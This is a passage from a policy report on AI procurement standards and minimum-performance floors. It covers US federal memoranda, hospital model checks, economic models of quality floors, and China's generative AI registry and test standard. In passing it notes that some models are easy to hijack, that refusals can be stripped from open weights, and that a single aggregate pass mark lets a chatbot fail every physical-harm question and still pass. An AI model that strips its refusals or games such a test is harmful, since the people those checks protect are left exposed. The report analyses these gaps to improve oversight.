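| EU model clauses, March 2025 | Duties based on the AI Act | No, buyer and supplier set the levels |
| UK guidance | Good purchasing practice | No |

M-25-21 comes closest to requiring measured safety. It applies to AI whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. They must stop using a system that doesn't meet these requirements, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. The requirements depend on what the system does, not who trained the model, so they also cover below-frontier suppliers. But each agency designs its own tests, so one could reject a product that another accepts.

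M-25-22 sets rules for government AI contracts. Suppliers may not use non-public government data to train commercial models without the agency's explicit consent, and agencies must be able to monitor how a product performs. The memorandum favours American AI. It excludes common commercial products that merely contain AI, such as word processors, even though many civil servants will first use AI in these products.

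M-26-04 implements President Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI". Agencies must require suppliers of large language models to follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and must collect documents such as a model's summary card and its acceptable-use policy. A model could satisfy both principles and still help someone write malicious software.

GSA's draft clause could have weakened some safeguards. It would have required American AI systems and barred suppliers from training on government data. It would also have let the government use a system for any lawful purpose, and prohibited the system from refusing work because of the supplier's own discretionary policies. There is a reasonable case for these last two terms, since elected governments should arguably decide what their agencies do. But many refusals rest on company policy, and such a broad clause would give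 a supplier little reason to keep those refusals in its government version.

FedRAMP has the most developed system of checks. Independent assessors examine how a cloud service controls access, records activity and fixes flaws. Unlike most AI rules, these checks cover hosts as well as developers. They would not detect that a host's compressed copy of a model had stopped refusing harmful requests. Detecting that would require the host-level tests described earlier.

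Bans on DeepSeek are based on where the product comes from. In early 2025, Texas, New York and Virginia barred it from state government devices, and Australia barred it from federal ones, mainly out of concern that a Chinese company would receive government data. A ban on the app doesn't necessarily stop an agency from running the same weights on an American server, which would keep the data in the country but leave the model's weak safeguards in place. Origin is also an unreliable guide to safety. American government testers found DeepSeek's models easy to hijack but GLM-5.2, which is also Chinese, fairly resistant. An American company could remove either model's refusals and still pass a test based on the supplier's nationality.

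A group of public buyers supported by the European Commission wrote voluntary clauses that authorities can attach to their contracts for AI. There is a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The full version covers risk management, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, but buyer and supplier must agree on the required levels. A city with technical staff could set a demanding standard, while a small town might copy whatever the supplier proposed. Britain's *AI Playbook*, published in February 2025, advises departments on buying and managing AI. A procurement note from the same month mainly concerns whether suppliers disclose their own use of AI.

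Governments' purchases suggest that they have given little weight to safety performance. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies their assistants for $1 for a year, and Google offered its assistant for 47 cents. xAI followed in September at 42 cents. In January 2026, while Grok's sexualised images were under investigation abroad, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would bring Grok onto its networks. The next month, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products because the company would not drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The dispute, which went to court, was about who decides how the military uses AI rather than about test results, but it shows suppliers that they can lose a customer over safeguards.

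Those prices also show that the suppliers were not seeking immediate revenue. Threatening to cancel a dollar-a-year contract puts little pressure on a supplier unless it expects larger contracts later or wants the reputation of serving the government.

### Hospitals, banks and insurers

Private institutions buy AI too, and many have legal reasons to be careful. The best evidence comes from American hospitals. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 survey to show that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, such as ones that estimate a patient's risk of getting worse. Most of these hospitals got models from the company that supplied their medical-records software. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had checked their accuracy on local data and 44% had checked them for bias.

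A large minority of hospitals used the models without checking their accuracy on local patients. Hospitals with high profit margins or in a larger health system were more likely to check. As with CMMC, the weakest organisations had the most difficulty, so patients at poor independent hospitals may get the least protection from purchasing standards. The survey covered what hospitals checked, but not whether they rejected models that performed badly or made suppliers fix them. It also predates most hospitals' use of chatbots.

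The available evidence on banks and insurers is mostly about what regulators expect of them. In 2023, American regulators added to the 2011 guidance on model risk by telling banks to investigate suppliers and monitor them during the contract. In a model bulletin adopted in December 2023, American state insurance regulators asked insurers to do the same for AI, and to seek the right to audit suppliers. Many states have since issued the bulletin. These documents give banks and insurers good reason to ask for test results, but nobody has published how many do, what pass marks they use or how many products they reject.

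Insurers could also put pressure on AI developers by charging less to companies whose products pass a test. But insurers can instead exclude AI from their cover. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm caused by generative AI. An exclusion protects the insurer without any testing, though it may still make policyholders more careful, since they would have to pay for the harm themselves.

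One advantage of private standards over government ones is that they can spread along a supply chain. If a hospital group tests its triage assistant, the small company that makes it may respond by testing the underlying model and choosing a better host. The CMMC experience suggests that companies at the top of the chain will sometimes demand more than necessary, because they bear the risk if a supplier fails but don't pay the supplier's costs.

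### Systems that no institution buys

Purchasing standards work best for products such as benefits chatbots, loan-scoring tools and hospital software, where one organisation buys on behalf of many people and has the means to check. Free consumer apps have no such buyer. A teenager who downloads a companion app can't ask for its test results, and its operator loses nothing if a government agency refuses to buy it. A school can block the app on its own devices but not on the teenager's phone.

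Suppliers can put pressure on the makers of some of these products, as OpenAI did when it cut off the maker of the Kumma teddy bear. Any company that sells access to a closed model can attach safety conditions to its contracts. An app that runs open weights on rented servers faces no such conditions unless the server company sets them.

Procurement standards have even less influence on people who run models on their own machines, such as the owners of the exposed Ollama servers, because they have no contract with a model supplier and no customers to satisfy. Malicious users can avoid any product that the standards have made stricter, and a criminal who has downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro has no need to meet them because he isn't trying to sell to a government.

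## Minimum-performance floors, from child care to Chinese chatbots

A minimum-performance floor also covers products that no institution buys, such as companion apps. The federal car standards were one such floor, and American child care, internet-connected devices and China's public AI services have floors too.

### When buyers can't see quality

The oldest economic argument for a floor is that good sellers leave a market where buyers can't recognise them. Economists call this the lemons problem, after the American slang for a bad used car. In 1979 Hayne Leland showed that it is a general feature of markets with hidden quality, and examined whether a minimum standard would help.

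In a hypothetical market, sellers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. A seller of quality q needs at least q dollars to stay in business, and a buyer who could see the quality would pay 1.5q, so every sale would benefit both sides. But buyers can see only the average. It is 50 at first, so buyers offer $75, and sellers with quality above 75 leave. The average then falls to 37.5 and the offer to about $56, so more sellers leave, and the cycle repeats until none are left.

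Now suppose the government bans sales below quality m. Sellers between m and the price p stay, their average quality is (m + p)/2, and buyers pay

p = 1.5 × (m + p)/2

which gives p = 3m. A floor of 20 therefore keeps every seller from 20 to 60 in business. A floor of about 33 keeps everyone above it. Any higher floor only removes more sellers, because there are no better ones left to bring back. Nobody in this example improves a product. The floor helps because it makes buyers confident enough to pay for good ones.

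Leland found that floors increase welfare in some markets but not all. They work best where buyers care a lot about quality, better quality costs little to provide, and demand doesn't fall much when prices rise. Making AI safer costs little when a cheap filter would prevent the harm. But demand for AI is often sensitive to price, since people may abandon a free app as soon as it starts charging. Leland also concluded that an industry setting its own standard will probably set it too high.

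In a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, Metzger agreed that the lemons problem is general but argued that it doesn't justify a floor by itself. Under a different assumption about suppliers' costs, quality is not always too low and licensing is not always desirable. An AI regulator would therefore need evidence of harm as well as evidence that users can't judge safety. The hidden-quality argument hardly matters for nudify services, because customers know what the product does and the people harmed are not the customers.

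### How a floor can raise quality above the minimum

Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, found that a floor can also improve products that already exceed it. In this model, sellers first choose a quality, which has a fixed cost, and then compete on price. They want their products to differ because similar products lead to price wars. When the floor forces the weaker seller to improve, the better seller improves too, to restore some of the difference in quality.

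A two-seller version shows the size of the effect. Suppose a buyer with taste t, spread evenly from 0 to 1, values quality q at tq. If the sellers offer qualities q₁ and q₂, with q₁ higher, price competition leads the better seller to charge

p₁ = 2q₁(q₁ − q₂) / (4q₁ − q₂)

This price falls to zero as the two qualities become equal. If developing quality q costs q²/2, a floor 50% above the weaker seller's original choice has these effects:

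| | No floor | With the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker seller's quality (index) | 100 | 150 |
| Better seller's quality (same index) | 525 | 534 |
| Better seller's price (index) | 100 | 93 |
| Share of people who buy | 79% | 81% |
| Weaker seller's profit (index) | 100 | 75 |
| Better seller's profit (index) | 100 | 83 |

The better seller improves by only about 2%, but its customers also pay 7% less. Both sellers lose profit. If the floor were about twice the weaker seller's original quality, that seller would lose money and leave, giving the better seller a monopoly. The better seller would then charge 16% more than it did with no floor, and only half of people would buy. A large company in such a market should therefore oppose a modest floor and welcome one high enough to remove its rival.

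Ronnen argued that the case for floors is stronger for safety products, which also benefit people other than the buyer. But the result depends on how companies compete. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, assumed that they choose how much to sell rather than what price to charge, and found that even a mild floor reduced total welfare. An app maker that can add customers at almost no cost looks more like Ronnen's sellers, while a host that must buy chips months ahead may look more like Valletti's. Harm to strangers is not included in either result, and it could justify a floor even when buyers and sellers lose from it.

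### Child-care rules and the supply of places

American states set minimum standards for child care by limiting how many children each staff member may look after. The best-known study of these rules, by Hotz and Xiao in 2011, compared child-care centres in 1987, 1992 and 1997. Stricter staffing rules reduced the number of centres, especially in areas with more poor families, but raised quality, mainly in richer areas, as measured by the share of centres with national accreditation.

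Lee, Sojourner and colleagues (2024) revisited the question in *Effect of Child Care Regulations on Child Care Markets*, using data from 2011 to 2017. Across counties, they found no statistically significant effect on the number of centres, though the estimates were negative and the reduction was largest among medium-sized providers in low-income areas. They also compared places within ten miles of either side of a state border, because centres there could avoid a strict rule by moving a short distance. Overall, they found limited evidence that staffing rules affected how much care people bought.

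The newer study weakens the case that floors reduce supply, but it could have missed a moderate effect. State rules changed only eight times in those years, and the largest change raised the required ratio of staff to children by about 12%. In low-income areas near borders, stricter rules were associated with more child-care jobs. That doesn't show that more children got care, because stricter rules require more staff for the same number of children. Lee and colleagues point out that a strict rule can increase demand by reassuring parents, as in Leland's theory.

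Parents probably pay for much of the extra staff. *Regulation and the Cost of Child Care*, from the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, finds that costs are 9% to 20% lower where each carer is allowed to look after one more infant. The rule may not explain all of that difference, because states with looser rules may also be cheaper for other reasons.

A nursery must hire another carer for every few children it admits, so large and small nurseries face similar costs per child. An AI company pays for a safety test once and can spread the cost over all its users. An AI floor would therefore raise prices for the average user much less than a child care floor does, but it would put small providers at a greater disadvantage.

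### China's registration of public AI services

China already has a floor for AI that covers companies of every size. Under measures adopted in 2023, the provider of a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must file with the national internet regulator before opening the service to the public. The provider of an app that only calls an already filed model through an API registers with a local office instead. Both kinds of service must display the model's name and their filing or registration number.

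The latest totals come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The earlier ones are from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026):

| Cumulative total | Services filed nationally | Apps registered locally |
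|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| February 28, 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The number of registered apps more than doubled in ten months, so the registration system is reaching businesses that build on other companies' models. California's SB 53 does not cover these businesses. The totals may include services that have since closed.

A national standard that took effect in November 2025 sets out the tests. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the full requirements. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups: 8 concern "socialist core values", 9 discrimination, 5 commercial violations such as copyright infringement, 7 the rights of other people, and 2 inaccurate or useless answers in fields such as medicine. Its main tests of a model's answers are these:

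| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% |
| Refuses questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% |
| Refuses questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% |

The two refusal tests work well together because a chatbot can't pass by refusing everything. The company must also check its training data, let parents limit children's use if the service is suitable for minors, and assess the model again after important updates. It must add to the question banks at least once a month. But the standard has no common set of questions, so two services can pass quite different tests.

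The main test also uses a single overall score, which can hide a serious weakness. The question bank must include at least 50 questions on each risk in the first two groups but only 20 on each of the others. A bank of 2,000 could have only 20 questions on endangering someone's physical or mental health. A chatbot could fail all 20, along with the other 120 on people's rights, and still pass with about 93%. If it instead failed the 400 required questions on socialist core values, it would score about 80% and fail the test. A separate pass mark for each serious hazard would fix this.

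So the Chinese floor covers both safety and political content, but gives political content more weight. The first group includes subversion, separatism and harm to the national image, alongside terrorism, violence and pornography, which many other countries also restrict. No item explicitly mentions help with hacking or biological weapons, though a catch-all for illegal content could cover it. This is consistent with the weak refusals of hacking requests in the government tests described earlier. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) judges that an earlier draft of the standard focused mainly on content the Communist Party finds objectionable.

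The floor may still have improved general safety somewhat. The Future of Life Institute attributes the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own leadership on safety. But DeepSeek scored only about half as much as the other two under the same rules, so companies can still differ widely above the floor.

The biggest gaps in the measures are that they don't apply to research or internal business tools that a company never offers to the public, and that they don't control what happens after a developer publishes a model's weights. A foreign host or a private user can therefore run a Chinese model without filing.

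Some services offered to the public also ignore the rules. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly digest, reports that the first phase of a government campaign dealt with over 14,000 non-compliant AI products, more than six times the 2,200 services and apps on the two registers in October. A registered product can also break content rules, and the regulator may count products differently in the campaign, so this comparison doesn't give an evasion rate. CSET questions how strictly companies follow the standard while racing to release new models.

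For a small company, waiting may cost more than testing. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that fil

ing in Beijing now takes two months on average, and that officials guide companies through the process one to one. A startup that spends $50,000 a month would still spend $100,000 before it could open to the public. Apps built on filed models can take a lighter route that avoids much of this burden, but a company can still build a harmful companion chatbot on a model that passed its tests. China has begun to address this with separate rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026. One of the 133 services newly filed in September and October was a human-like service.

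### Security rules for connected devices

Britain and the European Union have set a different kind of floor for internet-connected devices such as cameras, doorbells and toys. Many of the makers are small, buyers can rarely judge a device's security, and the owner may not be the one harmed when it fails. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of devices, mostly without their owners noticing, by trying about 60 common factory passwords. Its operators used the devices to knock websites offline.

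The British rules took effect in April 2024 and contain three requirements. A device can't have a default password that is easy to guess or shared across products. The maker must publish a way to report security flaws and say how long it will provide security updates. The law sets no minimum period, so a maker can comply by promising updates for a very short time. Importers and shops also have duties, so the regulator can act against them when the maker is abroad. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

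The best compliance data come from before the law. Britain published a voluntary code in October 2018, with these three requirements at the top. Surveys of more than 300 manufacturers for the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, found that the share with a public policy for receiving reports of flaws rose from about 10% in 2018 to only 27% in 2022, although such a policy costs very little. This is good evidence that a voluntary code fails to reach many small makers. It is weaker evidence about the mandatory rules, since the surveys covered manufacturers worldwide and didn't test the devices. To measure compliance now, somebody would have to buy and test a random sample of devices, including the cheap ones that foreign sellers post straight to customers.

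The European Union's rules are broader. Security requirements for wireless devices have applied since August 2025. The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most hardware and software with a data connection. It requires secure default settings and, normally, at least five years of security updates. Makers were due to start reporting exploited flaws in September 2026, and most other duties start in December 2027. Makers can assess ordinary products themselves, but certain more sensitive products need an outside assessment. Free open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

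These rules would do little about what a chatbot tells a teenager, but they show that a floor can require a simple practice without measuring how often a product fails. An inspector can check a default password in minutes, and the requirement won't become obsolete when a better model appears. The password default suggested earlier for Ollama would be such a rule.

### Floors and procurement compared

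A hypothetical example with ten providers compares a floor with a procurement standard. Each provider handles a million uses, and they cause 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 10 and 20 harmful failures, for a total of 50. The floor allows no more than six failures per million uses. The procurement standard allows no more than three, but it covers only a fifth of all uses, initially spread evenly across the ten providers.

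| Rule and response | Failures | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Floor: the two worst providers escape it | 50 | 0% |
| Procurement: every supplier improves only the version it sells to these buyers | 44.4 | 11% |
| Procurement: these buyers switch evenly to the six providers that already comply | 43.3 | 13% |
| Procurement: all but the two worst upgrade their whole product, and these buyers leave the two worst | 40.8 | 18% |
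| Floor: the two worst improve to six | 32 | 36% |
| Both rules: the two worst improve to six, and the buyers switch as in the 13% case | 28.9 | 42% |
| Floor: the two worst close, and their users spread evenly over the rest | 25 | 50% |
| Procurement: every supplier upgrades its whole product to at least the standard | 22 | 56% |

The procurement standard gives the best result only if the two worst providers upgrade for everyone. They account for 24 of the 28 failures it prevents. A provider that fails 20 times per million probably has little chance of winning government contracts, so it is the least likely to upgrade. The 18% case is more realistic than the 56% case, and it is half of what the floor achieves when the two worst providers comply.

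The floor's result depends just as heavily on enforcement. If the two worst providers evade it by operating from abroad under changing names, the floor achieves nothing, because the other eight already meet it. If the two worst instead close and all their users move to unregistered services that fail 20 times per million, total failures would rise from 50 to 60. A regulator could limit this by setting a floor that the bad providers can afford to meet and giving them time to do so.

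### What an AI floor could test

No assessor could verify a limit of six failures per million by sampling ordinary use. Even with no failures, the assessor would have to check about 500,000 uses to be 95% confident that the provider's failure rate was below the limit. A practical test has to concentrate on difficult cases, where failures are common enough to count. The pass mark then sets a standard for handling those cases, not a limit on how often the product harms people.

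The tests should depend on what the product does. For companions, an assessor could use conversations like Brewster's and set a minimum score, which California's companion law lacks. For image tools, the assessor could submit photographs of consenting adults and check whether the tool undresses them. Hosts would need the separate checks of fidelity and safety described earlier. Every service could also have to follow a few operating rules, such as keeping a contact for reports of harm.

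An assessor could take some questions from the benchmarks behind the Future of Life Institute's grades, including Stanford's HELM Safety and TrustLLM, but would also need private questions that are replaced regularly. Some products won't fit any existing test, and a regulator might have to rely on incident reports for those products until it has written a suitable test.

Few governments are ready to run such a system. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined 24 countries and found most were weaker at evaluating and verifying AI than at setting up institutions. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements in an area that includes the governance of open-source AI. A country could start with one or two hazards that have good evidence of harm and an existing test.

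If each company hires its own assessor, a small company pays the same fee as a large one, and assessors have a reason to be lenient. A regulator would avoid both problems by charging companies a small amount per million uses, choosing the assessors itself and letting small providers take the test for free. Large companies would object to paying for their competitors' tests, but they have the most users to protect and would pay no more per use than anyone else.

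Rules can keep pace with AI more easily if the law sets the duty and the regulator sets the test questions. The Chinese standard grew out of a technical document from February 2024 and took effect 20 months later, longer than the interval between several generations of AI models. But its question banks can change every month without a new law. Pass marks should rise as better safeguards become cheap, with enough notice for providers to adapt. Test results should expire quickly, like the host certificates proposed earlier.

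### Would a floor entrench large companies?

Small developers have a serious objection to these floors. The cost of proving that a product is safe may drive them out, even if they can afford to make it safe. A careful team of five could have a better product than a large company and still be unable to afford the paperwork, the assessor and the months without revenue. The market would lose good products along with bad ones, and users would depend on a few companies whose faults affect many people at once. Some of the lost products would be hard to replace, such as a health assistant in a language that no large developer serves well.

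Leland's warning about standards that an industry writes for itself strengthens the objection. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek were among about 40 organisations that drafted the Chinese standard. Their expertise is useful, and some smaller companies also took part, but a large company stands to gain from tests that it already has the staff to pass. The child-care evidence is also a warning, because the places that lost centres in the older study were often those with the fewest alternatives.

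The best reply is to scale the duties to a product's use and hazard instead of exempting small companies altogether. The developer of a recipe app with 2,000 users might only have to register and follow a few rules on practice. At two million users, the developer would have to publish test results and accept spot checks. A companion chatbot for teenagers would undergo a free crisis test before launch, however few users it had, and a full independent assessment once it became popular. Low-hazard products could open to a limited number of users while awaiting results, which would remove most of the cost of delay.

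Scaling requirements by use alone would leave too many failures uncovered. If exempt providers have 5% of use and fail twice as often as other providers, they cause about 10% of failures, which may be acceptable if the exemption keeps small companies in the market. If they fail 20 times as often, they cause just over half. The exemption therefore also has to depend on what the product does. AI companions, image tools that work on photographs of real people, and the more dangerous biological tools should get little or no exemption.

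Scaled duties also give dishonest operators a reason to look small. The owner of a nudify service could divide its customers among dozens of sites, each below the threshold. The law would have to apply the threshold to the combined use of all services run by the same people, as California's revenue test combines the revenue of affiliates. Regulators would often need help from payment and hosting companies to identify those people.
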